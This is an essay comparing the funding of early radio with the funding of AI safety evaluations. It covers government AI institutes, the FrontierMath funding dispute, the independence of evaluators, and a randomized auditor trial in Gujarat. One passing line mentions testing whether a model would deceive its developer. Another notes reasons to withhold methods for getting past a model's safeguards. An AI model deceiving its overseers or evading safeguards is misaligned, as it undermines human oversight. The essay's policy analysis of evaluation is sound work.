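Supporters of voluntary schemes want to reward developers for taking part. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which licensed private organisations check AI models against government standards, and companies that volunteer earn "a trusted signal" and more legal clarity. California passed a bill in 2026 to certify such organisations by 2028, according to Stan.

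Legal benefits could keep all five developers in the group. If joining also saved each of them $10 million a year in expected damages, even the least interested would value membership at $13 million, and all five would pay the $10 million fee. But the $50 million saved each year would come from compensation that people harmed by AI could otherwise have won. Since the clearinghouse costs the same amount, those people would in effect be paying for it.

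The government could instead buy AI only from members, as Thomas suggests for the period before Congress acts. That takes nothing from injured people, but it gives developers that don't sell to the government no reason to join.

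## Government budgets, and free riding between countries

A government can also pay for a service out of general taxes, without having to find out who uses it. Taxpayers can't decline to contribute, and the provider has no reason to turn anyone away. But legislators must be willing to spend the money, and they usually vote on it again every year. The US government paid for several early radio services this way and never tried to charge for them.

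### Time signals for ships, and for jewellers

The Navy's daily time signals, which began in January 1905, helped ships find their position. A navigator worked out longitude by comparing local time, taken from the sun or stars, with the time at a fixed reference point, kept by a chronometer on board. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so:

error in longitude = 15 degrees × error of the chronometer in hours

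If a ship's chronometer is wrong by four seconds, the navigator's longitude will be wrong by a sixtieth of a degree, or about one nautical mile at the equator. If it gains half a second a day, the error grows to nearly four miles after a month. A radio signal at noon let the navigator correct the error at sea. By October 1905, seven naval shore stations from New Hampshire to California were sending one.

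Jewellers also needed the exact time to set their customers' watches, and most got it by leasing a telegraph line from Western Union. In 1913 they could start getting it free from the Navy's powerful radio station at Arlington. According to White, a speaker had already told Indiana's retail jewellers how to "grab the time signals as they go by". E. L. McDowell of Arkansas City, Kansas, installed a receiver in his shop and boasted, "we are authority for time in this locality". By 1916 factories were also picking up the time signals.

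The jewellers were free riders, but they did not harm the service. The signals were worth more to the Navy's own ships than they cost, so the audience was what Olson called a privileged group. The Navy also chose the quality of the signals to meet its own needs. Observers found that the Boston signal ran two-tenths of a second behind Arlington's, a lag that mattered more to navigators than to anyone buying a watch.

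Farmers got a similar service from the Department of Agriculture, whose job already included keeping them informed. In December 1920 it began sending market reports from a government station in Washington. The Post Office was building a chain of stations across the country to guide its air mail pilots, and from mid-1921 many of these also sent market and weather reports. Adding the reports cost little because both they and the stations already existed. But most of the transmissions were in Morse code, so few farmers could understand them.

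### The federal programmes that never started

Robert Howell, an Omaha businessman, saw that voice transmitters would solve the Morse problem and that the stations could also carry news and entertainment. He put the idea to Will Hays, the incoming Postmaster General, over lunch in March 1921. Hays was soon planning a Bureau of Communications, which would send information from Washington to stations across the country, each with a range of 200 miles.

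The plan lost its main supporter when Hays resigned in early 1922, and his successors seem to have cared much less about it. It was also losing its purpose, because the government could now reach farmers through private stations. In December 1921 the Department of Agriculture and the Weather Bureau had begun authorising private stations to read out official reports. The boom of 1922 produced more than 500 private stations, which White says covered the whole country at no cost to taxpayers. The Navy's experimental station in Washington stopped broadcasting to the public in January 1923, and AT&T took over broadcasting major government events at its own expense.

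Howell, who was elected to the Senate in 1922, still thought the government should supplement the private stations, which he felt offered mostly vaudeville. His case was stronger than it seemed at the time, because many of the 500 stations depended on set makers and other owners who would not keep paying indefinitely. The government had compared a permanent public expense with private funding that was about to run out.

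The services that survived were cheap, plainly useful and part of some department's existing duties, and concerts were none of these. Missouri ran its own station from the state capitol, and a magazine writer explained in 1922 that officials there could not justify spending a farmer's taxes on entertainment alone and had to show that he was "getting his money's worth". The station closed in 1936, during the Depression. Britain made listeners pay for concerts through a separate fee, so the concerts did not have to compete with roads and schools in the yearly budget.

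### Public bodies that test AI

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities fits fairly well with governments' existing duty to protect people from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain emphasised this connection in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the Trump administration's term for AI.

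| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | A small team with no permanent head | More than 125 people in 2025 |
| **Access to models** | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it by law |
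| **Output open to everyone** | Testing software, research and a report on trends | Comparisons of models, until mid-2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice |

The figure for the British budget comes from the AI Security Institute's own description of its work, and amounts to about 95 pence a year per person in Britain. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Its parent ministry, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

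The institute's most widely shared product is Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. It puts questions to a model, records what the model does and scores the results, so a university or a foreign government doesn't have to write its own software for this. Inspect is close to a pure public good, apart from the maintainers' time.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, which is nearly two years of its current budget. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so most of its nominal support will be a gift in kind, like Nvidia's pledge of compute.

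The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends far less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per specialist, the present budget would pay for ten people and Obernolte's figure for a hundred.

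The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress told to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. But Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that Congress has not settled next year's science budgets, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December. This uncertainty makes it hard for an evaluator to offer someone a three-year job.

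### When a government tests but does not publish

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American centre test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. This lets testers measure what a model can do without having to get around its refusals.

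The centre had been publishing some of its results. For example, it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others on nine public benchmarks and on its own test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. A company choosing between models could read the comparison for free.

The centre then stopped publishing its reports. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials about reports that somebody had ordered the centre to stop. An executive order earlier that month had given the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are powerful enough for the government to review before release. Developers still submit their models voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

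The centre's management has also been unstable. It lost one director within days of his appointment in April and the next after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November the centre was still not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

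Public money doesn't guarantee a public good. The Navy could not have kept its time signals from jewellers without also keeping them from ships, but a government that tests a model can easily keep the results to itself. Other developers, foreign governments and customers then learn nothing, though the tests may still protect the public if the developer fixes the problems they reveal. There are good reasons to hide a method for getting past a model's safeguards. There seems to be much less reason to hide a ranking on public benchmarks, which costs almost nothing to publish once somebody has run the tests.

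The EU AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine developers. Its main contribution to shared safety work is a code of practice, published in July 2025, that describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. A chapter on safety and security covers how to assess severe risks. Developers anywhere can read it and copy the procedures, even if they sell nothing in Europe.

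### Grants for outside research

Governments also fund outside researchers. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. One programme, the Challenge Fund, offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

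Another, the Alignment Project, started in 2025 with about £15 million to give in grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Few other safety research programmes have combined resources from governments, companies and donors in different countries.

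The EU AI Office has instead bought outside help, offering contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical work on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The United States has concentrated on equipment, through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academic researchers access to computers, data and software. The committee that approved Obernolte's bill voted 29–0 to make the pilot permanent. It would support all kinds of AI research, with no fixed share set aside for safety.

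These sums are small even by the standards of private giving. The British £15 million is about $20 million, twice what the developers' AI Safety Fund began with but well below the $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research. Grants for open-ended research are also less protected than testing when budgets are tight, because officials can't easily show taxpayers what the money bought.

### The free-rider problem between countries

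When Britain gives away its testing software, foreign taxpayers benefit without contributing. Each government can therefore reason about the others much as a household in the radio example reasoned about its neighbours. Blomquist and colleagues argued in March 2025 that much safety knowledge is a global public good, meaning it is hard to stop any country from using it once it is published. Governments, like companies, may then spend too little on it. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government may fear that a competitor will spend the money it saves on more powerful AI.

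They looked for lessons in three older problems:

- **Climate and the ozone layer.** Controls on the gases that damaged the ozone layer needed the cooperation of countries that made them and countries that used them. Strict AI rules in a few places might similarly lead developers to move elsewhere. Climate negotiators also accepted that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", because poorer ones feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries.
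- **Nuclear safety.** Countries first wrote their own rules, often after an accident such as Three Mile Island, and international standards came later. AI safety could grow in the same way, which would let governments begin before they all agree.
- **Health.** Disease surveillance is only as good as its weakest part, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. But countries can share a vaccine once somebody has developed it, although in the COVID-19 pandemic poorer countries waited longer for their doses.

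Nuclear safety is the most encouraging of these examples, but also the least like a free-rider problem. A country that makes its own reactors safer gets most of the benefit, so it has a strong reason to act first. A country that publishes a method for controlling AI agents may get only a small part of the benefit.

Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about calling AI safety a global public good. If AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that could do most about it may feel less responsible. Developing countries may see safety rules as a way to keep them behind, particularly if powerful countries write them. And companies may do less research if they expect to have to give it away.

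The worry about responsibility seems the most serious. Clean air is a public good, but that doesn't mean the public should pay for the filter on a factory's chimney. Similarly, a developer can reasonably bear the cost of making its own model safe while governments share the cost of research that every developer can use. The term "public good" describes who benefits from safety work but doesn't settle who ought to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore propose further research instead of a particular policy.

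### What the institutes share, and who pays

Governments have so far shared methods more readily than money. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later the network changed its name, dropping the word "safety" and emphasising measurement and evaluation.

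Its members run joint tests, in which several institutes give the same model the same tasks, often in different languages, and compare their results. These tests can reveal that a safeguard works in English but fails in Swahili, or that two institutes got different scores only because they set up the test differently. Either finding is useful to every member, and no single institute could easily have produced it.

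The network has no large common budget, so each government mainly pays for its own staff and computers. At its launch, governments and an American foundation announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea promised the largest share, $7.2 million over four years. Part of the American contribution came from the US Agency for International Development, which the next administration shut down in 2025.

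Contributing in kind works well enough for joint tests, because a member that does no work gets no practice at testing and little say in the methods. It would not work for a $500 million research programme, because each member could wait for the others to pay and then read the published results.

### Would a rich country pay alone?

A country doesn't need the others' money if its own share of the benefit is larger than the whole cost. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, and that each country would bear a part of this in proportion to its share of the world economy. A safety programme costs $100 million. It is worth buying alone if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than

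cost / (country's share × $10 trillion)

| Who pays | Rough share of the world economy | Its loss in the disaster | Smallest reduction in risk worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All countries together** | 100% | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| **United States** | 26% | $2.6 trillion | 1 in 26,000 |
| **European Union** | 18% | $1.8 trillion | 1 in 18,000 |
| **United Kingdom** | 3.4% | $340 billion | 1 in 3,400 |
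| **Kenya** | 0.1% | $10 billion | 1 in 100 |

So even Britain should pay for a programme that removes a one-in-3,000 chance of such a disaster, whatever other countries do. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that powerful states may form a privileged group, like the Navy and the jewellers.

A country paying alone would still stop too soon. Suppose it could buy five programmes in turn, each costing $100 million and each less effective than the last:

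| Reduction in risk | Worth to the world | Worth to the United States | Worth to the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | $1.3 billion | $170 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $260 million | $34 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | $500 million | $130 million | $17 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | $200 million | $52 million | $7 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | $50 million | $13 million | $2 million |

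The world should buy the first four programmes. Acting alone, the United States would buy three, which captures almost all the possible gain, and Britain would buy one. This is much better than the radio households could manage, because each of these countries is so large. But the result depends on how quickly effectiveness falls from one programme to the next. If there were twenty more programmes like the fourth, the United States would buy none of them and the world would lose another $2 billion.

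On these figures, we would expect the United States to pay and Britain to free ride. But the British institute's budget is about eight times the American centre's, according to ABC News. American officials may think the danger is smaller, or expect their companies to pay for the testing themselves. The comparison also leaves out any spending by the National Security Agency.

Britain also gets benefits from its spending that it doesn't have to share. Its institute sees leading models before their release and trains experts who can advise ministers, and the Treasury hopes that better protection will give investors confidence. These benefits make it easier to justify spending that also helps other countries.

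A country cannot do everything by spending money, however. Britain can pay for a new way to test models, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, and its institute needs their agreement to get access. Britain also cannot make a careless developer in another country use the results. For goods that depend on the weakest link, a rich country may have to pay for other countries' precautions as well as its own, for example by training a poorer country's evaluators, though a rival government may not want the help.

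## How those who pay shape what is produced

By 1930 broadcasters in the United States and Britain had found lasting sources of funding. American networks relied on advertisers, and the BBC relied on a licence fee that the government set and collected. Advertisers and the government then influenced the programmes. Funders of AI evaluations can similarly influence what evaluators test and publish. The danger is greater for evaluations, because a test result is of little use if outsiders suspect that someone paid for a favourable one.

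### George Washington Hill and NBC

American sponsors usually bought whole programmes and decided what went into them. By the early 1930s their advertising agencies often hired the performers and wrote the scripts, while the networks supplied the studios and the stations.

George Washington Hill, president of the American Tobacco Company, shaped the programs he paid for more than most sponsors did. In 1928 he began paying for a dance orchestra on NBC to promote Lucky Strike cigarettes. He wanted well-known tunes, played at a danceable speed and without elaborate arrangements. According to a story radio historians often repeat, he made NBC executives dance at rehearsals so he could judge the music. His slogan, "Reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet", drew angry protests from confectioners.

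NBC tolerated a lot from Hill because he could always take his money to CBS. In Anderson and Coate's model, competition between stations protects listeners from too many advertisements. Competition between NBC and CBS also made each network less willing to refuse a sponsor. For example, both had banned the mention of prices in evening advertisements, but they dropped the ban in 1932, when the Depression had made advertisers harder to find.

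A popular programme had some power to resist its sponsor. Hill's company sponsored the NBC quiz *Information Please* in the early 1940s, and its creator, Dan Golenpaul, disliked the constant cigarette slogans so much that he went to court. In 1943 the quiz moved to a new sponsor, the food company Heinz. A less successful programme would probably have had to accept the slogans or close.

Sponsors had their largest effect on which programmes existed. A soap maker had no reason to pay for a lecture with a small audience, or for a play that might offend its customers. The networks filled many unsold hours at their own expense, sometimes with excellent programmes. In 1937, for example, NBC created an orchestra for the conductor Arturo Toscanini. But an unsponsored programme could lose its place whenever a sponsor wanted to buy the hour.

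### The BBC and the General Strike

Sponsors had no say over the BBC, but the government controlled its income and its legal right to broadcast. On the 1928 figures given earlier, the Treasury kept about £197,000 of that year's licence money, in addition to the Post Office's costs, which would have been enough to run the eight stations planned in 1922 for sixteen months. In the financial crisis of 1931, the BBC also gave up part of its own share. Listeners had paid the money for broadcasting but could not stop the government from spending it on something else.

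The government also restricted what the BBC could broadcast. Until 1928 the Postmaster General barred it from covering matters of political controversy, and after that it still could not give its own opinions on public affairs.

In May 1926 the trade unions called a general strike in support of the coal miners. Most newspapers stopped printing, so BBC bulletins became the main source of news for much of the country. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted the government to take over the BBC. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, preferred to leave it formally independent.

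John Reith, the head of the BBC, preserved its independence partly by rarely going against the government's wishes. The bulletins did report union statements as well as the government's. But Baldwin broadcast to the nation, while Ramsay MacDonald, the leader of the opposition, could not get permission to reply. When the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to appeal for a negotiated settlement, Reith learned that Baldwin would prefer him not to, and kept him off the air until the strike was almost over. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

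Resistance would have been risky because the government had not yet granted a charter to the public corporation that the Crawford committee had proposed. But Reith also thought the government was in the right, so nobody can say how much the BBC's dependence changed his decisions. A funder's influence is generally hard to judge in this way, since a funder rarely has to give an order if the people it pays can guess what it wants.

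American stations faced political pressure too, because they needed government licences. In 1924 AT&T declined to renew H. V. Kaltenborn's talks on WEAF after he criticised the Secretary of State.

### What listeners heard more and less of

The two systems produced noticeably different programmes in the late 1920s and 1930s:

| | American networks | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| **Light entertainment** | More comedy, dance music and serials | Less, and hardly any on Sundays |
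| **Talks and education** | Less, mostly in hours that sponsors had not bought | More, including regular broadcasts to schools from 1924 |
| **Politics** | Parties could buy airtime | The government limited it, especially before 1928 |
| **Criticism of the payer** | Little about sponsors or their products | Little about the government in a crisis |

Soap companies paid for so many daytime serials that people still call them soap operas. At the BBC, Reith, a strict Presbyterian, kept Sundays for religion and serious music. From 1933 Radio Luxembourg broadcast sponsored entertainment in English from the Continent, and a large British audience switched to it on Sundays. The BBC began systematic audience research only in 1936, whereas American sponsors had been counting listeners for years. The counts did not show how much listeners valued a programme, which was Minasian's complaint about advertising,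 but the BBC had broadcast for more than a decade without even that information.

### Who pays for tests of AI models

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, drew on 75 public system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For every evaluation a card cited, the researchers identified which organisation carried it out and who funded that organisation.

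Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, just over two per card. The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly on different developers' cards, and some took money from developers whose models they helped test.

The outside evaluators also shared many of their funders, a small group of philanthropists, companies and government bodies. Some overlap would occur by chance, so the researchers compared the actual funding with a random allocation and found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

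The study depends on what developers and funders choose to disclose. If a developer commissions a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the system card, the test does not appear in the data. A count also treats a quick benchmark run and a month-long investigation as one evaluation each. A map of funding can't show whether any funder changed a result, but it does show that much of the outside testing of a subject might stop if two or three of the main funders lost interest in it.

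Developers also test some subjects much less than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* used 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 third-party evaluations and interviews with developers to study how subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs are evaluated. It found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and was declining in areas such as environmental impact. A measurement of a model's energy use may be valuable to the public but do nothing for the company that pays for it, much like a broadcast lecture that no soap maker would sponsor.

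### FrontierMath and its sponsor

OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark gave it the answers to the problems. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. In a new version of its paper, dated the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

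A contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the online forum LessWrong. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that Epoch AI should have disclosed the funding and told the people writing the problems that their work might help to improve AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

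Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set.
- The holdout set would contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
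- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the announcement of o3.

The contract explains why Epoch AI did not tell the public that an AI company was paying. But it allowed Epoch AI to tell its mathematicians, so the fact that many of them did not know must have some other explanation.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on, and the holdout set is a fairly weak check. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems will often score between 19% and 31% on a set of 50 by chance. The set would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss an advantage of five percentage points.

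Refusing OpenAI's money would also have had a drawback, because researchers might have ended up with a smaller FrontierMath or none. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and says that building such a benchmark takes substantial resources.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. According to its client list, OpenAI paid it for further work in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a score but doesn't make the score more accurate, so evaluators still need a rule about who may see the answers.

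### The dispute over independent evaluators

The independence of outside evaluators matters more now that they have gained more access to developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that in September 2026 frontier developers promised outsiders access like that of their own employees. An embedded evaluator could examine how a developer trains and deploys its models, as well as the finished product. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders while questions remained about the field's independence and the state of its science.

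Later that month an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what evaluators wanted in return for lending developers their credibility. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The letter's main conditions are:

- No developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
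- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. A developer may remove sensitive details from a report, but only for limited reasons and within a time limit.
- Each developer should use several evaluators and let them make their disagreements known.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff doing similar work, and should be confident of continued funding if their findings are unflattering.

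The forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, an evaluator confirms that the developer did not control it and discloses possible conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the developer or working for it. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early users.

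The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks all this misses the main problem. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traced the connections between the forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and the charities that fund much of the field. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and that employees move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and regards AI as a major danger.

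Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity built on oil money paid the inspectors. He also applies METR's own test to the evaluators. METR tells its staff to list every possible conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many would, even if every evaluator is honest.

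People involved in the forum then pointed him to AEF-1, and he replied with a list of gaps in it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science:

| Connection | What AEF-1 asks for | Bak-Coleman's example | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A job with the developer** | Disclosure if someone works there during the evaluation | A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company | The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
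| **A competitor's investment** | Disclosure of the shares, but no ban on control by a competitor | Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 | Two American heart associations bar panellists with such ties from voting on affected recommendations |
| **A donor's investments in AI** | No disclosure | Donors to the forum's members | |

METR deserves some credit in the first example. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. In the second example, nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. An investor in one developer might prefer a harsh report on another, so it isn't clear which way the conflict would bias the findings.

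The first two gaps would be easy to close. Asking about the previous four years adds a few lines to a form. But banning everyone with such a history could leave nobody qualified to do some tests, because there are so few evaluators and the people best able to examine a frontier developer have often worked for one.

The donors' investments are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not identify a finding that an evaluator softened to please a donor. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic and gives millions to study whether AI could kill everyone has a financial reason to want reassuring results, but also a philanthropic reason to take alarming ones seriously. I expect such a donor to have more influence over which dangers evaluators study than over the results of a particular test.

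Donors could still have considerable influence over what evaluators study. If the main donors care most about catastrophes, evaluators will learn a great deal about cyberattacks and loss of control, and less about effects on workers or the environment, which developers also neglect. AEF-1 cannot fix this by requiring more disclosure, because telling readers who paid for the existing tests does not produce the missing ones. Either donors with different interests or a public body would have to fund the neglected subjects.

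### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, often less than the measurements alone cost, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

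The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, which was enough to do the work properly.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
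4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

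| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants** | 29% | About 5% |
| **How far auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations** | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, which rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

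The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from those in the old one. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the effect of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

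The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was willing to act on them.

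Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without rechecks could just enrich a dishonest auditor, and rechecks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be known for leniency. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that the effects might weaken over time if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

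### How far the remedy carries over to AI

AI audits now mostly work like Gujarat's old system. The Federation of American Scientists points out that safety claims rest on tests by developers or by evaluators they select. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but those auditors will also answer to the companies that pay them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit but leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

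An auditor under such a system gains by hiding a problem if:

chance that honesty loses the client × value of the client's future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million from a developer over the next four years, and an honest report has a 30% chance of ending the relationship. The expected cost of honesty is then $600,000. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $6 million in lost business, the expected penalty is only $300,000. Random assignment and a central pool would reduce the expected cost of honesty almost to zero. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would increase the expected penalty to $1.2 million.

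Koivula and Tlaie's proposed pooled fund and the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would both include parts of this remedy. But Gujarat had several advantages that AI lacks.

**There were enough auditors.** Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. If only two of them can test for a particular biological danger, and one has recently worked for the developer, only the other can be assigned, so the choice can't be random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive, as it would be in AI. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, though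 recent American history suggests this is not enough without a regulator.

**The plants could not easily refuse audits.** A plant that failed to submit one risked closure, although many got away with it. AI developers mostly take part voluntarily and decide what outsiders can see. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Even when a central pool pays its fee, an evaluator risks losing access by being honest if the developer can decline to readmit evaluators that embarrass it. An evaluator that needs access for its research may mind this more than losing the fee.

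A second team can check some results by repeating the test. Two teams that sample the same pipe a few days apart should get similar readings, and two evaluators that run the same benchmark on the same saved copy of a model should agree even more closely. But evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, or whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Paying them for accuracy on those questions could teach them to predict each other's opinions.

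**There were many plants to recheck.** A 20% sample of hundreds of audits produces a steady supply of rechecks, but if six developers each had one audit a year, there would be a 26% chance of no rechecks in a given year. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. That would be expensive, but with so few frontier developers, the total would be small compared with what they spend on compute.

Research funders, not the plants, paid for the audits in the new system, so the trial did not test a pool that depends on money from the companies under audit. If developers could stop paying into an AI fund whenever they disliked its findings, the fund's managers might learn to avoid harsh evaluators. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal and dilute the influence of the philanthropists Bak-Coleman worries about.

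The regulator's support also mattered. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the experiment's design and took part in the study from the start. The regulator could also punish the plants the auditors exposed. An AI evaluator can publish a damning report, but in most places no authority has to act on it.

Even an honest auditor can answer only the questions in its contract. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. No such list exists yet for AI audits, and a developer that helps to write it could keep an awkward subject out of every audit without influencing any auditor.
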